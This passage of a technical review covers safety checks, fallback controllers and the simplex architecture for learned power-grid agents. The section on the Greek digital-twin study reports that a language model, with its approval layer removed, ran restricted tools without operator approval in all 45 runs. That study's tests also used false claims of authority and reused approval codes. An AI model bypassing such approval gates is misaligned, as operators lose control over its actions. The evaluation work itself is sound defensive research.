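*Voltage-Sensitive Distribution Factors for Contingency Analysis and Topology Optimization* (Titz, Witthaut and colleagues, 2025) derives factors that include voltage changes, reactive power and losses. The method starts from an AC solution of the intact grid. The factor for an ordinary line becomes a two-by-two matrix, because phase angles and voltages affect each other. The results came much closer to full AC calculations than the DC approximation did. For the comparison, Titz and colleagues switched off voltage controllers and generator limits, both of which could change the outcome of an outage on a real grid.

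### Solving the outages as a batch

Another way to save time is to keep the AC equations and avoid repeating the preparation for each outage. The open-source solver lightsim2grid, which works with Grid2Op, has a function for this. lightsim2grid's *Contingency Analysis* includes a benchmark from August 2026 with 177 line outages on a 118-bus grid:

| Method | Time for 177 outages |
|---|---|
| lightsim2grid, as a batch | 11.4 milliseconds |
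| lightsim2grid, one obs.simulate call per outage | 0.36 seconds |
| pandapower, one obs.simulate call per outage | 11.12 seconds |

All three methods gave the same results. At these speeds, the 3.9 million simulations for the 2020 grid would take more than two hours with separate lightsim2grid calls and about four minutes as batches, not counting the time to set up each topology. The 2020 grid is smaller than the one in the benchmark, so the actual times would be somewhat shorter. On a 6,515-bus grid, the batch solver needed 4.1 seconds for 703 outages on one processor thread and 1.1 seconds on eight, so within a five-minute step it could check about 70 actions on one thread or fewer than 300 on eight.

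By default, lightsim2grid skips any outage that splits the grid and reports the flows as "not a number". In Python, the test "is this value greater than 1?" is false for these values, so a shield that checks only for loadings above 1 would accept the outages most likely to cut off customers. Since version 1.0.0, users can instead have the solver calculate flows for the largest remaining part of the grid, or produce a report that marks skipped outages. With either option, the shield still has to count a loss of supply as a failure.

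### Lines left off the list

Halving the list of lines halves the number of simulations, and Lehna and colleagues recommended using expert knowledge to choose a subset. In the 2020 contest, the opponent could attack only ten lines, so a list of those ten covers every attack with about a sixth of the simulations the full list requires. On a real grid, lightning can disable other lines too, and an agent tuned to those ten may be unprepared for their loss.

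Designers also leave out lines whose loss no action can remedy. On the 2022 competition grid, disconnecting line 93 always starts a cascade within three steps. If the check included that line, its loss could determine every candidate action's worst-case score, and the scores might no longer distinguish good actions from bad ones. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* therefore excludes line 93 from its N-1 check. This keeps the ranking useful, but a grid that passes can still collapse if line 93 is lost. Designers should separately report any line they exclude for this reason, so that operators know about the weakness and can reduce the risk by other means, such as redispatch or a new line.

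Even a complete list leaves out simultaneous losses. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) is a benchmark in which AI agents search for dangerous pairs of outages on a 39-bus grid. The grid's 46 lines and transformers form 1,035 pairs, and an agent may validate only 80 of them. The benchmark counts the worst 5%, or 52 pairs, as dangerous. It gives agents a tool that ranks the pairs with approximate outage factors, so that they can choose the most likely candidates to validate.

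### Rule-based and learned agents in 2023

Lehna and colleagues tested their N-1 actions on the 24 scenarios of the 2020 robustness track. They ran each agent with 30 random seeds, which changed the opponent's attacks among other things. They started with the rule-based agent that Huawei's team had used to train its neural network. They gave it the 300 N-1 actions, and then a second rule for when every loading was below 0.8. Under that rule, the agent simulated returning substations to their original layout and made the change if the predicted loading was lower.

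| Agent | Mean score | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule-based agent | 38.44 | 4.19 |
| With N-1 actions | 41.88 | 4.11 |
| With N-1 actions and return to the original layout | 48.90 | 4.67 |
| Learned agent with both | 49.12 | 4.08 |

Returning to the original layout added 7.0 points, while the N-1 actions added only 3.4. Both gains were statistically significant. Some of the 3.4 points may have come from having a longer list of actions, which grew from 208 to 508. A comparison with 300 extra actions chosen without the N-1 search would have separated the two effects.

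A follow-up experiment on the 2022 grid also points to the value of the original layout. In *HUGO*, Lehna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2024) let an agent steer towards complete grid layouts that had been stable in earlier runs. This raised the mean score by more than 10%, and almost all the chosen layouts were close to the original.

In the 2023 experiment, the scores of the learned agent and the best rule-based agent differed by 0.22 points, which was not significant (p = 0.85). The learned agent was a hybrid, because it also simulated its candidate actions, reconnected lines by rule and returned the grid to its original layout. The experiment therefore shows that learning added little to the score once both agents had the same actions and rules. Learning did save computing time, because the network's ranking led the agent to a suitable action sooner.

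Single-run results are also hard to compare because scores vary with the seed. The best rule-based agent scored from 41.8 to 58.2 depending on the seed, a range far wider than most of the differences between agents in the table.

### N-1 checks while the agent is running

More recent agents make the N-1 check practical by applying it to only a few actions. In *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control*, a neural network ranks 2,030 actions, and one version of the agent tests the top ten against the loss of each line except line 93. It picks the action whose worst loading across these outages is lowest. If each of the ten would leave an overload after at least one outage, it picks the action with the lowest loading when no line is lost.

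With 186 lines, this means up to 1,850 outage simulations per decision. At lightsim2grid's speeds, these would take roughly 4 seconds as separate calls or 0.1 seconds as batches, again excluding set-up time.

Over 52 scenarios and 20 seeds, the version with the N-1 check scored slightly higher on average than the version without it (44.43 versus 43.84). The paper credits the check with a further improvement, but the gain of 0.59 could easily be chance, since the standard error of the difference is about 1.1 points if the runs are treated as independent. The median score was slightly lower with the check.

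One possible reason is that the check comes too late. The agent acts only when a line's loading exceeds 0.9, and by then there may be no action that would let the grid survive the loss of another line. The three-bus network, with a loading of 0.80, would never trigger the agent, although losing line 1-3 would load the other lines to twice their limit. An activation threshold based on the worst loading after an outage would catch this case, but the agent would have to run the N-1 check at every step.

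The 2026 competition controller by Krame Kadurha and colleagues uses a narrower check that covers only outages the operator has announced. When a line is due to go out of service within an hour, the controller simulates the grid without it. If the simulated grid fails, or any line's loading reaches 1.3, the controller looks for a preparatory action. This feature acted in only 68 of the 764 local runs, but removing it significantly reduced the number of completed runs, from 706 to 689.

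Outage distribution factors made no detectable difference in the same tests. The controller used them to choose line openings and to keep its redispatch compatible with announced outages. It completed 702 runs without them for line openings and 700 without them for redispatch. An AC simulation checked the proposals whether or not the controller used the factors.

The full controller completed 189 of the 208 final test scenarios, even though its simulations of candidate actions ignore unannounced outages, and 99% of its decisions took less than 0.77 seconds. Its completion rate is weak evidence that a grid agent can do without a broader N-1 check, because the controller also exploited the competition rule that let it prevent most attacks.

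A precaution that takes less computation is to remove fragile layouts from the list of actions before the agent starts. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) excludes any substation layout that connects a load or generator to only one line. This rule needs no power-flow calculation and prevents a single outage from directly cutting off that load or generator. However, it does not detect overloads. For example, the three-bus network satisfies the rule with all lines in service, because every bus has two lines, but fails the N-1 check at 120 megawatts.

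Designers can also build the N-1 test into training. In *Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), an agent earns more reward when the worst loading after an outage is low. The largest part of its reward depends on how many consecutive time steps a layout stays stable. A layout is stable if no listed outage would bring any loading to 1 or above. The agent thus learns to prefer secure layouts, but it may still propose an insecure one, so a shield would still have to test its proposals.

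Language models can also run N-1 studies, but they are slow and add a source of error. *GridMind* (2025) gave six models a power-flow solver and asked for the five most critical lines on a 118-bus grid. The models took 25 to 93 seconds. Five named the same lines and reported a maximum overload figure of 137%, while GPT-5 Mini gave a slightly different list and a figure of 165%. Unless the models solved different cases, at least one of these figures is wrong. A shield can avoid this risk by calling the solver directly with a fixed list of outages.

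## What runs when an action is rejected

Rejecting an action stops only that action, while demand, generation and any existing overload continue into the next step. The fallback φ determines what happens then. It can be as simple as doing nothing, or it can involve asking an operator, which is slow. More complex fallbacks can solve more problems but need more information and time. An agent on a Grid2Op test grid has only about two five-minute steps to relieve an overloaded line.

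### Doing nothing

The do-nothing action needs no data or computing time, and it never violates a cooldown. It is a reasonable replacement when the grid is within its limits and is forecast to stay there, because the agent's proposed action was optional in that case.

A do-nothing fallback can be unsafe when a line is already overloaded. Suppose demand at bus 3 of the three-bus network rises to 156 megawatts, all supplied from bus 1. Two thirds of that power flows over line 1-3, which then carries 104 megawatts against a limit of 100. If the agent proposes opening line 1-2, the check rejects the proposal, and the fallback leaves the overload in place.

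| Action at 156 MW | Flow on line 1-3 | ρₘₐₓ |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 104 MW | 1.04 |
| Open line 1-2 or line 2-3 | 156 MW | 1.56 |
| Open line 1-3 | open | 2.60 |
| Generate 30 MW at bus 3 | 84 MW | 0.84 |

Grid2Op therefore disconnects line 1-3 on the third step. All 156 megawatts then go through bus 2, where the lines can carry only 60, and the town loses its supply. The veto was correct, since opening line 1-2 would have made the overload worse, but the replacement only delays the blackout by a few minutes.

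Generating 30 megawatts at bus 3 solves the problem, and 6 would be just enough. The generator must also increase its output quickly. If it can add 5 megawatts per step, line 1-3 carries 100.7 megawatts after the first step and 97.3 after the second, which is soon enough for the line to stay connected. If it can add only 2 megawatts per step, the line still carries 101.3 megawatts after the second step and disconnects.

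Robots usually have a better last resort than power grids. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), the first fallback is a braking manoeuvre that engineers verify in advance for every state in the robot's operating range. A grid has no equivalent manoeuvre, because customers keep drawing power whatever the controller does.

### Reconnecting lines and restoring the layout

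A fallback can also undo earlier changes by closing an open line or returning a substation to its original layout. This requires a record of the original layout and one simulation per change, which takes about two milliseconds on a 118-bus grid with lightsim2grid. If line 1-2 is open while 120 megawatts flow to the town, closing it lowers the loading of line 1-3 from 1.20 to 0.80. At 156 megawatts with every line in service, the fallback has no changes to undo.

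An overloaded line may disconnect before the original layout can be restored. If only one substation can change per step, restoring a layout that differs from the original at three substations takes at least three steps, and the shield has to check both intermediate layouts. A line that Grid2Op disconnected for overloading cannot be reconnected immediately, and it will overload again once reconnected unless the flow has fallen.

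The original layout may also be the one that caused the overload. Lehna and colleagues' agent returned to it only in quiet periods, so their rule for returning to it would not run during an emergency.

### Greedy and N-1 rules

A greedy fallback takes the action with the lowest simulated ρₘₐₓ, so its running time grows with the list of actions. Simulating every topology action once on the 2020 competition grid would take more than two minutes with separate lightsim2grid calls. The fallback's success also depends on which actions are listed. Opening any line in the three-bus network at 156 megawatts is worse than leaving the grid alone, so a greedy rule that can only switch lines does nothing. Adding redispatch to the list would let it find the solution.

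An N-1 fallback avoids fragile layouts that a greedy rule would accept, at the price of many more simulations.

de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2024), in *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions*, tested both rules, first as agents in their own right and then as fallbacks for a neural network. Their test grid had 14 substations, 20 lines, 5 generators and 11 loads. They cut month-long scenarios into single days and restored the original layout at the start of each day. An agent completed a day if the grid survived until midnight.

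The greedy agent acted only once ρₘₐₓ reached 0.97. The N-1 agent followed a longer procedure:

1. If ρₘₐₓ is below 0.97, do nothing.
2. Otherwise, simulate every action and keep those with a predicted ρₘₐₓ below 1.
3. Simulate each remaining action again with each listed line out of service, and choose the action with the lowest worst-case loading.
4. If no action passed step 2, or if every action that did would lead to an immediate collapse after some outage, choose greedily.

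Step 3 is more lenient than a full N-1 check because it can accept an action that would leave an overload after an outage, as long as the grid does not collapse immediately. The list also leaves out lines whose loss made the grid almost impossible to operate. The N-1 agent had no procedure for a grid that had already lost a line, so the greedy agent took over during unplanned outages.

With all lines in service, the greedy agent completed 99.7% of days and the N-1 agent completed all of them. The N-1 agent took twice as many actions (51,716 compared with 25,843), partly because it often chose a robust layout that left the loading above 0.97 and then had to act again at the next step.

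de Jong and colleagues then trained neural networks to imitate the two agents, using about 196,000 examples. The examples came from the N-1 agent on the intact grid and from the greedy agent on grids with one line missing. On new examples, the networks chose the same action as the expert 76% of the time. Many of the errors occurred where near-identical grid states had led to different expert actions. de Jong and colleagues suspect that the experts' simulations used forecasts that the networks did not receive.

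One bad action sometimes made a neural network acting alone fail a whole day, so de Jong and colleagues added a verification step that simulates each proposed action. The step replaces the action with do-nothing if the predicted ρₘₐₓ is both above 1 and higher than the current ρₘₐₓ. If the current ρₘₐₓ is 1.05, an action that lowers it to 1.03 is allowed even though a line stays overloaded, but an action that raises it to 1.08 is replaced.

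Two hybrid agents added a greedy or N-1 fallback, but both still replace a rejected proposal with do-nothing. The fallback starts only when the current ρₘₐₓ reaches 1, regardless of whether a proposal was rejected. From then on, it chooses the action without using the neural network.

The hardest test had an opponent that disconnected a random line from a list of six for four hours, twice a day.

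| Agent | Days completed, all lines in service | Days completed, unplanned outages | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 59.8% | 46.6% | near zero |
| Greedy rule | 99.7% | 81.8% | 677 ms |
| N-1 rule | 100% | 92.4% | 4,700 ms |
| Neural network alone | 96.3% | 86.3% | 0.6 ms |
| Network with verification | 99.0% | 89.6% | 11 ms |
| Network, verification, greedy fallback | 99.9% | 93.8% | 33 ms |
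| Network, verification, N-1 fallback | 99.97% | 95.2% | 93 ms |

With unplanned outages, verification with do-nothing as the fallback reduced the share of failed days from 13.7% to 10.4%. Verification with the greedy fallback reduced it to 6.2%, and with the N-1 fallback to 4.8%. As the three-bus example suggests, blocking bad actions is not enough once a line is overloaded, because the controller also needs an action that relieves the overload.

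The greedy rule performed worse than the neural network when each acted alone, but it improved the network's performance when used as a fallback. A rule's score as a full-time agent is therefore a poor guide to its value as a fallback. The greedy rule ignores future outages, but this matters less when it acts only in emergencies and the network, which had learned partly from the N-1 agent, handles the rest.

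This does not explain why both hybrids also beat the N-1 agent. De Jong and colleagues suggest that the network rarely proposes unusual actions, and that common actions may be more robust because they suit many grid states. They did not test this explanation.

They do not report how often the fallbacks ran, but the decision times allow a rough estimate. If a greedy fallback takes as long as the greedy agent does alone, the rise in the average from 11 to 33 milliseconds means that the fallback made about 3% of the timed decisions. The same calculation gives just under 2% for the N-1 fallback. The hybrids are so much faster than the rules they contain because those rules run so rarely. A control system still has to allow for the full 4.7 seconds whenever the N-1 rule runs. That delay fits easily within a five-minute step on a 14-bus grid, but it would be a problem on a grid with thousands of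 actions and lines.

### When no candidate passes

At 156 megawatts, no switching action in the three-bus network passes the check, and neither does leaving the grid alone. A controller without redispatch must still choose one of these options. Most grid designs, including the N-1 agent and the verification step of de Jong and colleagues, relax the test in this case. This makes sense because a loading of 1.03 leaves more time for operators and later actions than 1.30 does, but passing the relaxed test no longer shows that the grid is within its limits. The controller should record the relaxation and warn the operator.

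Another option is to ask the agent for a new proposal. Ceusters, Ramirez Camargo and colleagues (2022), in *Safe reinforcement learning for multi-energy management systems with known constraint functions*, call this method GiveSafe. The agent receives a penalty for each rejected proposal and chooses again until a proposal passes. The method needs no separate fallback, but the published algorithm sets no limit on attempts, so it would never finish if no acceptable action existed. A designer would have to add a limit and decide what happens when the agent reaches it.

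*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* describes what a robot does when it has no acceptable action. The robot first brakes. If that fails, it backs up to the last position from which it had an acceptable action, then searches again with more candidates and a shorter planning horizon, and finally calls a human operator. The last two steps carry over easily to a grid, but backing up does not, because demand and wind have changed since the grid was last safe and the old layout may no longer suit them.

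Real operators can also disconnect some customers to protect the rest. In the three-bus example, cutting 6 megawatts of demand brings line 1-3 back to its limit and keeps the other 150 megawatts supplied. Grid2Op treats any loss of supply as a game over, so scores on its test grids don't measure how well an agent or a fallback would use this option.

### Conventional controllers

A conventional controller follows a fixed rule or solves an optimisation problem. For the overload on line 1-3, a rule could calculate the necessary redispatch directly. Each megawatt of production that moves from bus 1 to bus 3 takes two thirds of a megawatt off the line, so removing the excess of 4 megawatts requires

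4 / (2/3) = 6 megawatts.

The rule would move 13.5 megawatts to bring the loading down to 0.95 instead. The calculation is almost instant and easy to audit. The rule fails if the generator is at its maximum, ramps too slowly or is out of service, or if the change overloads another line.

Ceusters and colleagues tested a rule-based fallback, called SafeFallback, on a simulated site with its own heating network. The site had a gas boiler, a heat pump, a combined heat and power (CHP) unit, wind and solar power, a battery and a heat store. A learning agent chose settings every 15 minutes. A check used models of each unit to predict its heat output, and rejected any combination of settings whose total output differed from heat demand by more than 15%.

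The fallback ignored the heat pump and both stores, and divided the demand between two units:

- below the CHP unit's minimum output of 0.5 megawatts, the boiler supplies all the heat
- between 0.5 and 1 megawatt, the CHP unit supplies all of it
- above 1 megawatt, the CHP unit runs at full output and the boiler supplies the rest

Even this short rule can assign the boiler less than its minimum output. At a demand of 1.1 megawatts, it assigns the boiler 0.1, but the minimum is 0.2. The resulting error is about 9% of demand, which the tolerance would allow. With a stricter tolerance, the fallback's error would sometimes exceed it, and nothing would catch this because SafeFallback does not run the check on the fallback's own action.

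When the fallback takes over, the agent learns from two records. The first contains the fallback's action and its reward. The second contains the rejected action and a penalty, which discourages the agent from proposing it again. The second record also uses the outcome of the fallback's action, because nobody knows what the rejected action would have done.

The study scored each controller by a combined penalty for energy costs and for failing to match heat demand, so lower scores are better. It averaged the scores over five runs, each with 15 simulated years of training.

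| Method | Penalty before training | Penalty after training | Heat mismatch after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without a check | 14.22 | 5.04 | 21.0% |
| GiveSafe | 6.09 | 5.14 | 10.0% |
| SafeFallback | 5.33 | 4.90 | 10.1% |
| OptLayer | 6.48 | 4.85 | 10.4% |

OptLayer, an earlier method, solves an optimisation problem to find the acceptable action closest to the rejected one, and runs that instead. Before training, its mismatch was 15.6%, slightly above the tolerance, because it relied on simplified linear models.

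Before training, SafeFallback's agent proposed random settings, most of which failed the check, so the fallback controller chose most of the settings used. The penalty at that point was 5.33, and training lowered it by only 8%. An unconstrained agent needed almost two and a half simulated years to match that initial penalty. A good fallback therefore keeps penalties low early in training, but it also leaves the agent less room to improve.

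More complex fallbacks solve an optimal power flow, a calculation that finds the cheapest settings within the grid's limits. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) describes one for distribution grids. It takes over when the learned controller is in unfamiliar conditions, and sets generators, batteries, capacitor banks and transformers for a single time step. To make the problem solvable, the optimiser replaces the exact AC equations with a convex relaxation, a looser version that is easier to solve but can accept settings the exact equations would rule out. A shield should therefore check the result with an AC power flow. Because the optimiser plans only one step at a time, it may also empty a battery that the grid will need an hour later.

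An optimiser also depends on the same measurements as the agent. Zhang tests the detection of unfamiliar conditions partly on falsified sensor readings. If an attacker has changed the readings an optimiser uses, it will solve the wrong problem, however reliable its method. Handing control to the optimiser helps only if the agent's judgement is at fault or the optimiser has separate measurements.

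A conventional optimiser can also fail, as Krame Kadurha and colleagues' redispatch optimiser did when it acted alone. A fallback of this kind needs the same tests as the agent it replaces.

### Fallbacks in homes and energy communities

Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues (2024) later tested a similar design on physical equipment in *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning*. They built four copies of a house's electrical circuit, with real batteries, solar panels and grid connections, and used electric heaters to imitate household demand and car charging. For 48 days in spring 2024, they rotated four controllers among these circuits: a learning agent, a simple rule, a decision tree, and model predictive control, which plans ahead with a model and forecasts.

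Every five seconds, a safety layer checked whether the controller's settings would keep the house within its grid limit of 9.2 kilowatts. If not, the layer moved them to the nearest acceptable values, or switched to a fallback if they were too far from acceptable. The fallback put the battery in self-consumption mode, in which it stores surplus solar power and discharges to cover demand in the house. The layer also recalculated how fast the car could charge, because charging at full power could trip the main circuit breaker even in this mode.

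Ruddick and colleagues counted how often the layer corrected a setting, but not how often it used the fallback. The trial still offers some evidence about the fallback, because the simple rule, which used the battery for self-consumption and charged the car immediately, was nearly the same.

| Controller | Electricity cost over 48 days | Energy drawn or fed in above the grid limit |
|---|---|---|
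| Simple rule | €171.7 | 408.4 Wh |
| Decision tree | €171.7 | 27.1 Wh |
| Model predictive control | €172.8 | 295.5 Wh |
| Learning agent | €216.1 | 593.9 Wh |

The simple rule triggered the safety layer more often than any other controller. In self-consumption mode, the battery emptied quickly on evenings with little sun and high demand, and then could not offset the car's charging. The trial made this worse by requiring every battery to be full again by 15:00, which sometimes meant recharging it while a car was charging. A fallback can therefore be safe for the next few minutes but use up the reserve that would have kept the house within its limit later.

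The rule matched the two more sophisticated controllers on cost and beat the learning agent, which was still in training and had spent only 12 days in each house. Based on these 48 days alone, an owner would have had no reason to run the agent. It would have to improve later to be worth using, and the trial was too short to show whether it would.

The safety layer also failed at times. Some batteries delivered less power at low charge than their documentation indicated, so the layer relied on power that was not available. For the first half of the trial, the layer accounted only for active power, the part that does useful work, and one house's main breaker tripped because its total current was too high. The layer's solver also crashed in about 0.03% of its runs, or roughly 250 times per controller. A design therefore needs a fallback for when the check returns no answer, as well as for when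 it rejects an action.

*Control of Renewable Energy Communities using AI and Real-World Data* (Fonseca, Sousa and colleagues, 2025) describes an energy-community project in Portugal in which a "Fail-Safe Supervisor" inspects every command from a learning agent before it reaches a battery or car charger. The supervisor blocks commands that would charge a car faster than the hardware allows or discharge a battery below a critical level, and instead applies a simple control rule or settings an operator chose in advance. The design also calls for these fallbacks when sensors give unexpected values or communication fails for a long time. The software runs on a computer in each building, so it can keep working without an internet connection.

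No test so far could show whether the supervisor works. Fonseca and colleagues ran the agent in a simulation based on 18 months of data from four homes, where it cut the community's average daily peak by 9% and its energy costs by about 5%. They give no figures for how often the supervisor intervened or how the homes fared when it did.

### A human decision

A human operator can use information that no simulator has, such as a call from a neighbouring grid or a repair crew at a substation, and can choose options that the agent lacks. The operator needs a clear account of the problem, the rejected proposal and the alternatives, and enough time to consider them. Planners usually have that time, but a Grid2Op agent's two steps leave less than ten minutes when a line is already overloaded. Hurried operators also make mistakes, as the dispatchers did at Landesbergen in 2006.

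A design with human approval must also prevent the software from going ahead without it. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) tests this on a simulated model of the Greek transmission grid with 35 buses and 46 lines. An operator types a request, and a language model selects from nine approved tools, for example to retrieve measurements or run a power flow. A separate software layer checks each call, and three of the tools require the operator's approval.

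When the model proposes one of these three, the layer suspends the call and creates a single-use approval code. The code is valid only for that operator, session, tool and set of inputs, and expires after five minutes by default. The operator confirms the call through a separate action in the control-room display, so approval cannot come from the model or from a persuasive message in the conversation.

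Mylonas and colleagues ran 118 tasks three times with each of four language models, 1,416 runs in total. The tasks included false claims of authority and attempts to reuse an old approval code. No tool that needed approval ran without it. When they removed the layer and gave one of the models direct access to the tools, it used them without approval in all 45 runs that should have required it. Switching off only the approval step had the same result. The layer added 12 to 16 milliseconds per request, while the language model took about two seconds.

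This is strong evidence that the gate works as software, whether or not the model follows instructions. It is weaker evidence about human decisions on a live grid. The three tools that needed approval simulate line outages and start forecasts, so none of them switches grid equipment. The test program also approved the proposals automatically, in place of an operator. In the main series of 590 runs, three proposals listed one line when the request listed two. The gate correctly held them for approval, but catching the mistake would have required an attentive person. Mylonas and colleagues plan a control-room study to measure whether operators catch such errors.

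An approval step also needs a rule for when the operator does not answer. In the Greek system, the code expires and the action does not run, which is harmless for a forecast. If the action is a redispatch that would relieve line 1-3, the same rule means that nothing is done when the answer is late, and the line disconnects. A system for live control could instead apply a pre-approved conventional rule when the time runs out and report the resulting action to the operator.

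The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they serve as safety components in the management and operation of the electricity supply. An agent that prevents overloads could well qualify, while one that only lowers costs might not. For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires human oversight, including a way to stop the system in a safe state. Article 15 requires them to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which may be achieved through technical redundancy that may include backup or fail-safe plans.

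Article 15 permits a fallback but does not strictly require one, and it does not say what a fallback must achieve. Article 14 demands more of a grid agent than it may seem to, because switching the agent off at 156 megawatts would not leave the three-bus network in a safe state. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including electricity supply, they now start on 2 December 2027.

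## When control passes to the fallback and when it returns

A fallback has to start early enough to work. In the three-bus network at 156 megawatts, a generator that could add only 2 megawatts per step was too slow to keep line 1-3 connected, but it would have succeeded if it had started one step earlier. Control engineers' theory of when to make such a switch sets a stricter test than most grid shields apply.

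### The simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the idea in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains it with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program, bubble sort, always sorts a list correctly, but cannot prove the same of a much faster one. They can still use the fast program safely if they restrict it to rearranging the list, check that the result is in order, set a time limit, and use bubble sort instead if the result is wrong or late.

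A control command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. Sha instead judges the state the command leads to. The system accepts any command, good or bad, that keeps it within the range of states the simple controller can handle. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is complex and was new with that aircraft. The secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been flying for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions in which the secondary one can keep it stable.

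In the usual terms, the complex program is the advanced controller, the simple one is the baseline controller, and a decision module switches between them. A state is recoverable if the baseline controller can keep the system safe from then on. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give the example of a rover whose baseline controller brakes as hard as it can. From speed v, with a maximum deceleration a, the rover stops after

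v² / (2a).

A rover travelling at 4 metres per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared needs 4 metres to stop. If it is heading for a wall 3 metres away, its state is still safe because it has not hit anything, but the state is not recoverable because the baseline controller can no longer prevent a collision.

The safety argument is a short induction. Let R be the set of recoverable states, β(x) the baseline controller's action in state x, and f(x, a) the state that follows action a. By definition, R contains no unsafe state, and if x is in R, then so is f(x, β(x)). The decision module applies

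u = a if f(x, a) is in R, and u = β(x) otherwise.

Suppose the system starts in R. If the advanced controller's action passes the test, the next state is in R. If the action fails, the baseline controller acts, and the next state is in R by definition. The same holds at every later step, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. This is true however poor the advanced controller is, even if it is an untrained neural network.

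However, the safety guarantee holds only if the function f covers every disturbance that can occur and the system stays safe between one decision and the next. Faults in the advanced controller must not be able to corrupt the decision module or the baseline controller. Someone must also prove that the baseline controller works. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) point out in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* that many designs only assume that it does, and so lose the guarantee.

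Equipment failures can also invalidate the proof. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha note in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how the system behaves, so a design made for the intact system may no longer work. Losing a line changes a grid in this way. A set R meant to remain valid after a line loss must therefore exclude states such as the three-bus network at 120 megawatts, which makes the N-1 check part of the definition of recoverability.

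### What a one-step check misses

A grid shield's rule looks like the simplex rule, but it tests whether the next state is within limits, and the grid may be unable to recover from such a state. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that physical systems have inertia, so by the time the next state is unsafe, it may be too late to correct course. Cooldowns and ramp limits have a similar effect on a grid.

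The table follows the earlier cooldown example step by step. With no generator at bus 3, the agent opens line 1-2 based on a demand forecast of 95 megawatts, but demand then rises to 105.

| Minute | Demand | Loading of line 1-3 | Line 1-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 MW | 0.63 | Agent opens it |
| 5 | 95 MW | 0.95 | Open, in cooldown |
| 10 | 105 MW | 1.05 | Open, in cooldown |
| 15 | 105 MW | 1.05 | Open, in cooldown |
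| 20 | 105 MW | Grid2Op disconnects the line | Cooldown ends |

At minute 5 the shield receives the new forecast and predicts the overload. Closing line 1-2 would bring the loading down to 0.70, but the line is still in cooldown. The only other switching actions would cut off the town. The action at minute 0 passed the check but took the grid out of the recoverable set. Substation changes carry the same risk. If relieving the next overload requires changing the same substation again, the agent has to wait.

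The do-nothing action is rarely a baseline controller in the simplex sense either. In at least half of the scenarios on the 2022 competition grid, doing nothing from the start could not keep the grid running for the full week.

A stricter shield would treat the cooldowns, the overload counters and the generators' outputs as part of the state. After simulating the agent's action, it would simulate the fallback for several more steps, and accept the action only if the fallback kept the grid within its rules throughout. In the example, four steps of simulation with the right forecast would reveal the problem. But such a test covers only the forecasts it uses and the period it simulates, and the induction holds only if the fallback works indefinitely.

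The fallback also has a deadline. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, criticise existing backup controller designs for setting no time limit on correcting an unsafe course. Grid2Op's overload counter sets such a limit explicitly. Maderbacher and colleagues' method can handle time limits of the form "whenever A happens, B must follow within time t", but they tested it on a simulated racing car, not a grid.

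### A certificate for a microgrid

A microgrid is a small network of power sources and loads that can run either connected to the main grid or on its own. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, built a full simplex architecture for one. Their advanced controller, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, controlled the voltage of a solar array's inverter, the device that turns direct current into alternating current. The safety rule required this voltage to stay within 3% of 0.48 kilovolts.

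The baseline was a droop controller, a conventional method that adjusts voltage in proportion to reactive power:

dv/dt = v⁰ − v + k (Q* − Q)

Here v is the voltage, v⁰ its nominal value, Q the reactive power the inverter delivers, Q* its target and k the strength of the response. If the inverter delivers more reactive power than its target, the voltage settles slightly below nominal.

To prove that the droop controller is safe, Damare and colleagues used a barrier certificate. This is a function h of the system's state that is negative in every unsafe state and, while the baseline controller is in charge, satisfies

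dh/dt + σ(h) ≥ 0,

where σ is an increasing function with σ(0) = 0. If σ(h) = h, for example, h can shrink no faster than e⁻ᵗ, which never reaches zero. A system that starts with h above zero therefore stays there and never becomes unsafe, so every state with h above zero is recoverable. An optimisation program found suitable functions in the form of polynomials with 41 to 92 terms.

The decision module needs to know whether h will still be positive after one more control period η under the neural network's proposed action u. It estimates this with a Taylor series:

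ĥ(x, u) = h(x) + Σᵢ hⁱ(x, u) ηⁱ / i!

where hⁱ is the i-th derivative of h over time and the sum runs from i = 1 to n. Let λ(u) be an upper bound on the error of this estimate. Control passes to the droop controller if

ĥ(x, u) − λ(u) ≤ 0 or x is not in Aᵣ(u).

The set Aᵣ(u) contains the states far enough inside the system's operating range that applying action u for one period cannot take the system outside it. The second condition is necessary because the error bound holds only within that range.

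Control returns to the neural network when

h(x) ≥ m η |dh/dt| and x is in Aᵣ,ₘ.

Aᵣ,ₘ, where m is greater than 1, leaves a margin for m periods instead of one, so h would take at least m periods to reach zero at its present rate of change. This is a rule of thumb, because the rate can change.

Suppose, for example, that h falls by 0.05 per millisecond under the network's action, the control period is 3.2 milliseconds, and the error bound is 0.01. If the higher terms of the series are negligible, h will fall by 0.16 in one period, so the decision module switches to the droop controller once h is 0.17 or less. With m = 3 and h changing at the same speed under the droop controller, control returns to the network only when h reaches 0.48.

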